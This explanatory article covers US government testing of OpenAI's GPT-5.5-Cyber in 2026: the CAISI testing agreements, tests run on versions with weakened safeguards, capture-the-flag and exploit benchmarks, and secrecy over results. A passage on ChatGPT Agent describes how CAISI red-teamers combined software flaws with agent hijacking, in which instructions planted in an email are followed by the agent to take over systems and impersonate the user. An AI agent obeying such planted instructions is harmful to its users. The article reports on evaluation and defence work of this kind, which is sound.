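# US government testing of OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in May 2026

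## What OpenAI announced in May 2026

GPT-5.5-Cyber is a version of GPT-5.5, the general-purpose model that OpenAI released in April 2026. OpenAI trained the Cyber version to refuse fewer security tasks and offered it only to users it had vetted. On 5 May 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that the US government had received early access to GPT-5.5 for national security testing. He added that OpenAI was working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test upcoming models, including GPT-5.5-Cyber. The same day CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. On 7 May OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber.

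CAISI is the office in the US Commerce Department that tests advanced AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, in NIST's release on the three new agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI was not among the new signatories because it already had an agreement. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements date from August 2024 and that CAISI had since renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

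The public evidence that CAISI tested GPT-5.5-Cyber is limited to Lehane's own words, which described work still under way. *OpenAI provided GPT-5.5 to US for national security testing, executive said* (Rozen, 2026), the Reuters dispatch on Lehane's post, is one sentence long and covers only GPT-5.5. CAISI's release mentions neither OpenAI nor GPT-5.5-Cyber, and CAISI has published no results for the Cyber version. OpenAI has since released two newer models of the same kind, GPT-5.6-Cyber in August (Jungco, 2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Security Testing*) and GPT-6 Cyber in November (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*).

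### Flaws, exploits and the tests that use them

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone crash a machine, read data or take control in a way the programmers never intended. An exploit is code or a method that uses the flaw. Many people can find a flaw but get no further. It may sit behind other defences or give an attacker only limited access, so that an attack on a real system needs several exploits combined. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, its restricted model of April 2026, the model's ability to build exploits worried staff most. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model could turn flaws into small building blocks and combine them into complete attacks.

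Cyber attack and defence require the same skill because the work is the same until the last step. A defender has to find a flaw before anyone can fix it, and often has to build a working exploit to show that the flaw is serious or that the repair holds. An attacker does the same work, then uses the exploit against someone else's machine. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) calls this skill "inherently dual-use", and OpenAI concluded that risk depends on the user as well as the model. A developer that trains its model to refuse every request for an exploit also denies help to defenders. OpenAI offers cyber versions to vetted users to avoid this problem.

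Much of the testing consists of self-contained hacking puzzles called capture-the-flag tasks. The testers hide a piece of text, the flag, behind a flaw in a program or website. The model solves the puzzle if it recovers the flag, so scoring needs no judgement. The skills tested include finding vulnerabilities, reverse-engineering (figuring out how a program or attack works from the traces it leaves) and breaking into web applications, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*.

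A puzzle of this kind tests one skill, but a real intrusion requires many in sequence. To test for that, evaluators build a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which the model must carry out a multi-step attack. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, has one that imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete. A model can do well on puzzles and still fail partway through a longer attack. Performance on the two kinds of test can also improve at different rates. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag tasks and a larger advance on multi-step attacks.

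A checkpoint is a saved version of a model at one point in its development. Developers save many checkpoints, and the one that testers receive may differ from the one that customers later use, so a test score may not hold for the released model.

*Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI's action plan for cyber defence, describes several layers of safeguards against misuse. Training shapes what the model will refuse. Automated programs called classifiers sort requests by risk to catch abuse as it happens. Staff can also monitor accounts afterwards, cut a user's quota, require new proof of identity or withdraw access.

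Safeguards make it harder to measure what a model can do, because a refusal gets the same score as a failure. Developers therefore frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, as NIST noted in its release. GPT-5.5-Cyber is a product for customers, not one of these test versions, and it still blocks some requests, such as those for credential theft and writing malware.

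### From Mythos Preview to the limited preview

The events that led to Lehane's post began on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, meaning flaws unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, and automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine. Maintainers had patched all of these flaws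 by the time Anthropic described them.

Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws before malicious users got similar models.

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury to make sure they were preparing, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Those called included the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. By the end of the week, the Bank of Canada had met the country's major lenders on the same subject, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White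 House's National Economic Council, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out." Anthropic acknowledged discussions with US officials, but it made any wider release of such models depend on better safeguards, not on official clearance.

OpenAI responded to Mythos Preview a week later, on 14 April, by launching GPT-5.4-Cyber, the predecessor of the May model. It offered the model to the highest tiers of Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for giving verified security workers models with fewer cyber restrictions. GPT-5.4-Cyber refused fewer requests and could analyse compiled software without the source code. Two days later, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had given CAISI and UK AISI access to the model to evaluate its capabilities and safeguards.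 Lehane's statement in May thus described an arrangement that OpenAI had already made for the previous model.

On 21 April OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber in Washington to about 50 cyber defenders from across the federal government, most of them in day-to-day roles. That week it also began briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and it was working with state governments on access. Axios reported this in *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*. At the Washington event, Lehane argued for OpenAI's approach over Anthropic's, saying that a guarded model for everyone and a permissive one for vetted defenders would let even local water utilities use advanced tools.

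OpenAI published its action plan on 29 April. Sam Altman, its chief executive, then announced on X that GPT-5.5-Cyber would start reaching "critical cyber defenders in the next few days". Dataconomy (2026) reproduced the post with the date 30 April, while PYMNTS's *OpenAI Will Arm Critical Cyber Defenders With Frontier Model* dates it 29 April, probably because of time zones.

On 30 April UK AISI also reported that GPT-5.5, the general model, came close to Mythos Preview at simulated attacks. Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to match its model's cyber skills, but the lead had lasted about three weeks. By the time Lehane posted on 5 May, the worry that Mythos Preview had set off concerned more than one company's models. The White House was discussing executive action on how AI companies release such models, and an executive order followed in June.

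### Testing, use and release

News reports in these weeks conflated government testing, government use and release to vetted defenders. In government testing, evaluators measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. In government use, agencies use the model in their own work, for instance to find flaws in their ageing systems. Release to vetted defenders is a product launch, in which banks, utilities, security firms and public agencies that pass the vetting become customers.

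In April, CAISI was able to test models that some other agencies could not use. It had GPT-5.4-Cyber for evaluation by 16 April. SecureWorld reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* that US government agencies could not use the model when it launched and that OpenAI was still in talks about access. Agencies that applied went through the same vetting as commercial customers. Access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview was also uneven. Axios found that in late April CAISI and the National Security Agency had the model, while CISA, the civilian agency that helps to protect federal networks and critical infrastructure, did not. The National Security Agency had access even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. An intelligence agency that tests a hacking model may also be learning how to use it, so outsiders cannot easily tell its testing from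 use.

The announcements of GPT-5.5-Cyber fall into the same categories. Altman's post was about release, and in it he promised to work with the government on trusted access. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* described the federal government as one of the recipients, which is government use. Only Lehane's post was about testing. A headline saying that OpenAI is "giving the government" its cyber model could mean that the government is evaluating the model or that it is a customer. Government use is much weaker evidence of safety than an evaluation, because scanning its own code with a model does not show an agency how the model behaves when an attacker uses it.

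OpenAI limited the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview it launched on 7 May to defenders responsible for critical infrastructure, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), which recommends GPT-5.5 under Trusted Access, an intermediate level of access, for most other security work. The preview was still more open than Anthropic's Mythos Preview in one respect, because defenders could apply for access. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* contrasted OpenAI's application route with the roughly 40 organisations that, by the outlet's count, had Anthropic's model.

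The preview opened two days after Lehane made the testing public, but that interval does not show how long CAISI had the model. The public record does not show when testing of GPT-5.5-Cyber began or ended, or which checkpoint CAISI received. Testing may well have started before 5 May, since Lehane described it as in progress. It may also have continued after the preview opened, because CAISI's agreements cover assessment both before and after release. There is a partial precedent from April, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber and disclosed the evaluators' access two days later, in wording that suggests evaluations were still to come.

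On 7 May, OpenAI also mentioned its own "alpha testing" (early trials before a launch) of GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI said users had automated parts of their red-teaming (attacking a system with permission to find its weak points) and confirmed serious vulnerabilities in critical systems. It did not identify those users, and nothing in its description suggests that CAISI was among them.

Little in the order of events suggests that CAISI's tests cleared the model for release. Altman promised the rollout on 30 April, five days before Lehane mentioned any testing of the Cyber version. When the preview opened, OpenAI said conversations with security leaders in federal and state government and in business had informed its approach, but it did not credit CAISI. CAISI may have sent OpenAI its findings privately, before or after the launch, but neither has said publicly that the preview had to wait for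 a result.

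## What the testing agreements provide for

CAISI tests OpenAI's models under a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement on how two organisations intend to work together. Such memoranda are not legally binding, as *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) pointed out when the two companies signed theirs. NIST has outlined the terms in press releases and a presentation. These outlines are good evidence of what CAISI's testers are allowed to do with a model, but not of what they did with GPT-5.5-Cyber.

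### What the testers get

CAISI has access to a model before release, which leaves the developer time to change the model or its safeguards. It also has access after release, so it can test the product customers use, including any last-minute changes.

Besides testing versions with weakened safeguards, CAISI may attack the safeguards themselves. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed a waiver of the company's terms of service among the agreements' provisions. The waiver lets testers jailbreak a model (get around its refusal training) and probe it for security flaws, for which an ordinary customer could lose their account.

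A test of GPT-5.5-Cyber with its safeguards off would measure how well it can hack. A jailbreaking test would measure whether a vetted user, or someone with a stolen login, could get the model to write malware it is supposed to refuse to write. CAISI has not disclosed whether it ran either test.

Evaluators from other agencies can take part in the testing and regularly give feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which CAISI chairs. Its founding members in November 2024 included the National Security Agency, CISA, the National Institutes of Health, and the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By May 2026, more than 10 agencies were taking part. Members contribute expertise and technical infrastructure, develop new tests, and run joint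 red-teaming exercises. The National Security Agency and CISA are the most clearly relevant members for testing a hacking model.

TRAINS also sends results back to its members. NIST told its advisers in March that one goal of TRAINS is to distribute findings to national security agencies for use in their own work. But membership did not guarantee access to the models. CISA already belonged to TRAINS in April, when it was waiting for access to Mythos Preview.

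CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations is the only public measure of how much it has used its access. NIST did not break down the count, so it is unclear how many evaluations concerned OpenAI or hacking. The total seems to include tests from both before and after release. A single evaluation might be anything from an automated run of a few benchmarks to a month of expert red-teaming.

### How the 2024 agreements changed

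Under the memoranda that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, the office was to receive "major new models" before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The office and the companies would also research together how to measure capabilities and safety risks and reduce those risks. The office planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

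Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the office new directives when it became CAISI in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) set out voluntary agreements with developers and a focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Lutnick also directed CAISI to assess foreign models and the state of international competition. A month later, the White House's AI Action Plan called for national security evaluations of AI. The renegotiated memoranda reflect the directives and the plan, but NIST gave no date for the memoranda. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that a spokesperson told reporters on 5 May that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs".

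Lutnick's directives had CAISI lead "unclassified evaluations", but by May 2026 its agreements supported testing in classified settings. Classified testing would let evaluators use material they could not show a company, such as intelligence on how foreign hackers work. It also makes the results more likely to stay secret.

The stated purpose also changed. The office wrote mostly about safety research in 2024, but in 2026 it wrote about national security, voluntary product improvements and keeping the government informed about AI competition. The provision for access before and after release stayed the same. The 2026 announcement does not mention the British institute, but NIST still listed it in March among the partners that have a memorandum with CAISI.

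This comparison is based on announcements, which are weaker evidence than the agreements themselves. For example, the sentence about classified settings comes from a release about Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI's renegotiated memorandum probably has a similar provision, but NIST did not say so explicitly.

### The ChatGPT Agent case

CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 led to a fix. ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that operates a computer and uses websites for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the fullest account of the collaboration.

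CAISI's team received early access, which helped it understand how the system worked, and later attacked the released product. The team found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent could access in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

The team used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. At first it thought they were useless to an attacker because other protections in OpenAI's design blocked their use. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them. CAISI had experience with this method, having built a copy of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and published its first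 hijacking experiments in January 2025. The combined attack on ChatGPT Agent succeeded about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

Nearly all of these details come from OpenAI, the company being tested. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the work happened and led to security improvements, and refers readers to the companies' own posts for the findings. CAISI evidently did not dispute OpenAI's account, but it did not publish its own.

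The ChatGPT Agent case is good evidence that CAISI can find serious flaws and that OpenAI acts on them quickly, but it is less useful as a guide to GPT-5.5-Cyber. The danger with ChatGPT Agent was that an outsider could harm its user, and OpenAI could remove that danger by repairing software. The main danger with a hacking model is that its user could harm other people, using the same skill that makes the model valuable to defenders. If CAISI had found GPT-5.5-Cyber alarmingly good at attacks, OpenAI could have tightened the safeguards, admitted fewer users or delayed the release, but it could not have removed the skill in a day without ruining the product for defenders.

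OpenAI's account also gives an example of how much a developer can choose to share with testers. From May 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. It also switched off the system that bans accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI noted that real attackers would have had none of these advantages, so some of the failures would have been much harder for them to find. OpenAI has not said whether CAISI had comparable access when it tested the cyber models.

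### What the terms leave open

CAISI announced the agreements without publishing their texts, so outsiders cannot check what a developer has to provide. The 2024 announcement covered "major new models", a phrase that NIST did not define. GPT-5.5-Cyber might not count as one, because it is a variant of a model that OpenAI had already released. OpenAI evidently chose to include it in testing, as it had GPT-5.4-Cyber. According to the May release, developers "frequently" supply versions with fewer safeguards, which implies that sometimes they do not. NIST also did not promise that testers would get the final checkpoint.

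The public terms set no minimum period for testing, and a hurried test tends to understate what a model can do. IFP, a think tank that has estimated the cost of CAISI's work, points out that performance increasingly depends on scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in many steps. Evaluators have to experiment to find the setup in which the model performs best. They then have to read through hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a task properly, solved it by brute force or failed because the question was flawed. The executive order of June 2026 provided for up to 30 days of early access, but under a separate voluntary scheme that began after the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview.

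The published terms do not let CAISI delay a release. CAISI gives its findings to the developer as feedback, and the developer can choose whether to make improvements. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. The government has other powers, and later in 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models. According to Transformer, CAISI's evaluations had little influence on that decision.

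A company may still find it hard to ignore a bad result. The June order disclaims any mandatory licensing, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine raised the possibility that officials with early access could use the review period to press developers for concessions. The same could happen under CAISI's memoranda, and the public would probably not hear of it.

### A small office

CAISI has little money for this work. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in the 2026 fiscal year. A loan of another $10 million from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings its budget to about $15 million, according to IFP, a think tank that wants Congress to spend more. IFP estimated that even a minimal version of the office would need $26 million a year, and that one able to do all its work under the AI Action Plan would need $84 million. The administration requested $27 million for 2027,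 in a budget it prepared before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out.

Transformer reported that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. It also said CAISI's technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's models, are widely regarded as among the best in Washington. CAISI is therefore mainly short of staff time, because a team this size, covering hacking, chemical and biological risks, and Chinese models, can give any one model only limited attention. TRAINS may make up some of the shortfall, but NIST has not disclosed how many people other agencies contribute.

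CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Chris Fall replaced him and was in charge when Lehane mentioned the GPT-5.5-Cyber tests. Fall resigned after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the office to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. By then the office had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It still had no permanent director in early November.

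### The dispute over secrecy

Under the memoranda, CAISI shares its evaluation results with the developer in confidence, to help improve safeguards and testing methods. NIST has not mentioned any duty to publish them. The AI Action Plan does call for evaluations of Chinese models to be published "as appropriate", and CAISI has released critical reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some of CAISI's scores for GPT-5.5 are also public.

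Within a week of the May announcement, the Commerce Department removed it from its website without giving a reason, Rozen (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The text survives in a copy that NIST emailed. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the executive order, though CAISI was to continue testing internally. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources, linked the instruction to growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A testing framework that the White House finalised in August was still unpublished in September, CBS News reported, and CAISI was still not publishing in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US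 center for AI safety* (2026).

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A developer that hands over an unreleased model without safeguards is sharing trade secrets and, with a model like GPT-5.5-Cyber, a tool that criminals would want, so it will want a promise that neither gets out. A report describing a successful jailbreak would also help attackers until the developer fixed the flaw.

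OpenAI also argues for voluntary terms on the grounds that continuing collaboration can go deeper than a single evaluation before launch. Its work with UK AISI supports this, since OpenAI built special configurations for the testers as their results came in. That kind of help is hard to require by law. But OpenAI also benefits from an arrangement it can leave, and a less cooperative developer could comply with the same terms while sharing much less.

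Critics complain that outsiders have to take the testing on trust. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected to relying on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House in June to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". In his letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he accepted that there were national security risks, including the theft of American technology, but argued that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. ABC News reported that some critics also worry that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the industry, now that its staff informally report to the White House. Supporters of the new reporting arrangement said it might bring CAISI more prominence and money.

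Transformer found that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models, listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. Outsiders have little way to tell whether CAISI's smaller team found less, or found as much and reported it privately or in classified form.

The security argument is strong for exploit details and unfixed flaws, but much weaker for basic facts such as which checkpoint CAISI tested, for how long and with which safeguards switched off. After fixing the ChatGPT Agent flaws, OpenAI described them in general terms and gave the attack's success rate without explaining how to repeat it. CAISI could do the same for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

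## What CAISI measured in GPT-5.5

CAISI has published nothing on GPT-5.5-Cyber, so its results for the general model, GPT-5.5, are the closest public evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model on 23 April, briefly describes the hacking tests CAISI ran before the release but gives no scores. CAISI published scores for GPT-5.5 on 1 May, in a report on a Chinese model. Neither organisation has said whether these scores come from the tests OpenAI described.

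### Two versions of the model

OpenAI gave CAISI two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for the hacking tests. One was a "representative launch checkpoint", close to what customers would get. The other refused fewer hacking requests.

Testers need the reduced-refusal version because refusals would otherwise hide abilities that an attacker might later unlock with a jailbreak. When SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested GPT-5.5 for biological risks, OpenAI switched off the content filters around the model, but the model itself still refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little from one of the tests.

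Testing the launch checkpoint shows how much help an ordinary user would get. The results can also be compared with those from the altered version, because training a model to refuse less can change it in other ways. SecureBio noted that the checkpoints it tested differed slightly from the released model, and it planned to repeat its evaluations. OpenAI did not say how closely CAISI's checkpoint matched the release.

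The results from the reduced-refusal version would be more useful for understanding GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also refuses less, but OpenAI did not report them separately.

### Better scores, little change for the experts

CAISI ran GPT-5.5 on a set of capture-the-flag tasks and a vulnerability discovery benchmark. According to OpenAI, the model outperformed earlier GPT models on these tests. CAISI's specialists also tested it by hand on finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them and choosing targets, and saw only a "marginal increase" over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model for programming. They used the launch version and switched to the reduced-refusal version when they hit refusals.

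Both findings can be true, partly because they may compare GPT-5.5 with different models. OpenAI said the specialists compared it with GPT-5.3-Codex, but for the benchmarks it mentioned only "previous GPT models." OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability High, the level below Critical. In OpenAI's own cyber ranges, GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12, and the newer GPT-5.4 passed 11, so GPT-5.5 looks like a bigger advance over GPT-5.4 than over GPT-5.3-Codex.

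Benchmarks can also make a small improvement look large, because a nearly solved puzzle counts as a failure. If many puzzles are slightly too hard for the older model, a slightly better model will solve a lot of them. A specialist who works with both models may find the newer one only a little more helpful.

The specialist also supplies some of what the weaker model lacks. OpenAI attributed GPT-5.5's higher pass rate on its cyber ranges to persistence, which matters much more when a model works alone than when an expert can tell it to keep going. When OpenAI had GPT-5.5 attack real, well-defended software, the main bottleneck was judgement about which leads deserved more effort. An expert provides that judgement whichever model they use.

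These explanations are plausible but can't be tested from OpenAI's account, which leaves out how many specialists took part, how long they had and what tasks they set. The specialists may have had too little time to find out what the new model could do.

If the specialists were right, a skilled attacker who already had GPT-5.3-Codex would have gained little by switching to GPT-5.5. Their judgment is less reassuring about unskilled attackers, who have to let the model do most of the work, so the benchmarks are probably a better guide to how much those attackers would have gained.

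CAISI tested GPT-5.5's biological capabilities in the same period, again using a reduced-refusal version. It found no broad increase in capabilities relevant to national security over a "helpful-only" GPT-5, which complies with nearly any request. This comparison is easier to interpret than the hacking one because both models had reduced refusals. For the hacking tests, OpenAI did not say whether CAISI's specialists also had a reduced-refusal version of GPT-5.3-Codex.

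### A benchmark of 285 hacking puzzles

CAISI's public scores for GPT-5.5 come from its reports on Chinese models, which use GPT-5.5 as an American reference. On 1 May, CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which included CTF-Archive-Diamond, a benchmark CAISI built from 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 46%, and GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, solved 32%. DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored 32%, but CAISI ran it on only some of the challenges and estimated the rest statistically.

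The challenges come from a training platform at Arizona State University, apparently from its CTF Archive. Hacking competitions usually last a day or two, and the organisers then take the challenges offline. In *CTF Archive*, Gupta, Gabani and colleagues (2025) describe preserving more than 650 challenges from over a decade of competitions, each in a ready-to-run environment, so that students could keep practising.

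CAISI needed hard puzzles because easier ones could no longer measure the best models' ability. GPT-5.5, for example, had reached the ceiling of OpenAI's own professional-level capture-the-flag test. Because puzzle sets differ in difficulty, scores from different benchmarks are not comparable. In December 2025 CAISI reported that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of the previous summer, scored 73.5% on an older set called Cybench, but GPT-5.5's 71% on the newer set does not indicate a decline.

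CAISI ran the models with the standard ReAct agent from Inspect, an open-source testing framework. The model reasons about what to try, runs a command and reads the output, then repeats these steps until it submits an answer or uses up its budget.

The budget was 1 million weighted tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on another Chinese model, says that output counts in full, unique input at 23% and total input at 2%. Total input has a low weight because an agent rereads its growing record at every step. For example, a model that writes 300,000 tokens and reads 20 million, of which 1 million are unique, uses 300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 930,000 weighted tokens, just within the limit.

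A larger budget would probably have raised the scores. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 on its own short tasks, performance kept improving up to the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. The two budgets are closer than they look, because 50 million tokens of mostly repeated input might come to only one or two million weighted tokens.

For its July report, CAISI tested GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards, such as classifiers that block requests, switched off. The model kept its refusal training, and CAISI did not test a version without it. The July score on CTF-Archive-Diamond was 70.5%, the same as the May score before it was rounded to 71%, so both probably come from the same run. If so, the 71% did not come from a reduced-refusal checkpoint like the one OpenAI supplied in April, and any puzzle GPT-5.5 refused to attempt would have counted as a failure. Together with the limited budget and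 the simple agent, this would make 71% a conservative estimate of the model's ability.

The July report added ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test of how well models build exploits. It covers 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It then builds the most powerful exploit it can. Sixteen flags mark its progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes, and the score is the percentage of flags it captures.

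| Model | CTF-Archive-Diamond (%) | ExploitBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 38.1 ± 1.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 21.4 ± 0.9 |

The margins are standard errors. GPT-5.5's five-point lead over Mythos Preview on the puzzles could easily be chance, but Mythos Preview's lead of more than 16 points on ExploitBench could not. GPT-5.5 was about as good as Anthropic's model at puzzles and clearly worse at building exploits, the skill that had most worried Anthropic's staff. The May report could not have shown this because it had no ExploitBench results and did not include Mythos Preview. OpenAI's newer models are now well ahead of GPT-5.5, and two of them have solved the hardest British cyber range, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

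### How the overall score works

In the May report, CAISI also gave each model a single overall ability score: 1260 for GPT-5.5, 999 for Opus 4.6, 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 749 for GPT-5.4 mini. It used an approach inspired by item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from a table of which students answered which questions correctly. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. This lets it compare models tested on different tasks, because solving 70% of a hard set takes more ability than solving 70% of an easy one.

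The chance that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). If two models with abilities θ₁ and θ₂ attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out and the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂). The formula therefore predicts that the better model has the same advantage in odds on every task.

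On CAISI's ability scale, a model with a 200-point lead has three times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 was 261 points ahead of Opus 4.6, which gives it 3^(261/200), or about 4.2, times the odds. How much this raises the success rate depends on how often Opus 4.6 solves the task. If Opus 4.6 solves it half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are 4.2 to 1 and it should solve the task 4.2 / 5.2 of the time, or about 81%. The prediction for GPT-5.5 is about 32% if Opus 4.6 solves the task 10% of the time, and about 97% if Opus 4.6 solves it 90% of the time.

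The "three times" figure is rounded. In July CAISI described the scale as ten times the odds for every 400 points, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 4.5 times those of Opus 4.6 and raises the 81% to 82%. The statistical uncertainty matters more, because CAISI's 95% confidence intervals were 28 points either side for GPT-5.5 and 27 for Opus 4.6. If the two errors are independent, the true odds ratio is probably between 3.6 and 5.6.

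The score covers five equally weighted fields (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), so it does not show that GPT-5.5 was four times as good at hacking. A perfect result on a set of school mathematics problems helped raise GPT-5.5's score. CAISI calculated a separate score for hacking in July, but it published the results as a chart without listing the numbers. CAISI and its British counterpart used the same approach later that month in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

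Even a score for hacking alone is based on the assumption that one number can describe a model's ability, and CAISI's own results don't fit that assumption well. A rough calculation from overall success rates puts GPT-5.5's odds of success at about 2.5 times those of Opus 4.8 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, but only 1.1 times on ExploitBench. Under CAISI's formula, the two ratios should be much closer. GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.8 was evidently larger on puzzles than on building exploits, which a single score can't show.

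Statisticians developed item response theory, the method CAISI used, for human test data. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI benchmark data often differ from such data. An exam may have thousands of students and a few dozen questions, while CAISI had 35 models and many hundreds of tasks. That is probably enough to show that GPT-5.5 was well ahead of Opus 4.6 overall, but gaps of a few dozen points mean little.

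### Whether outsiders can repeat the tests

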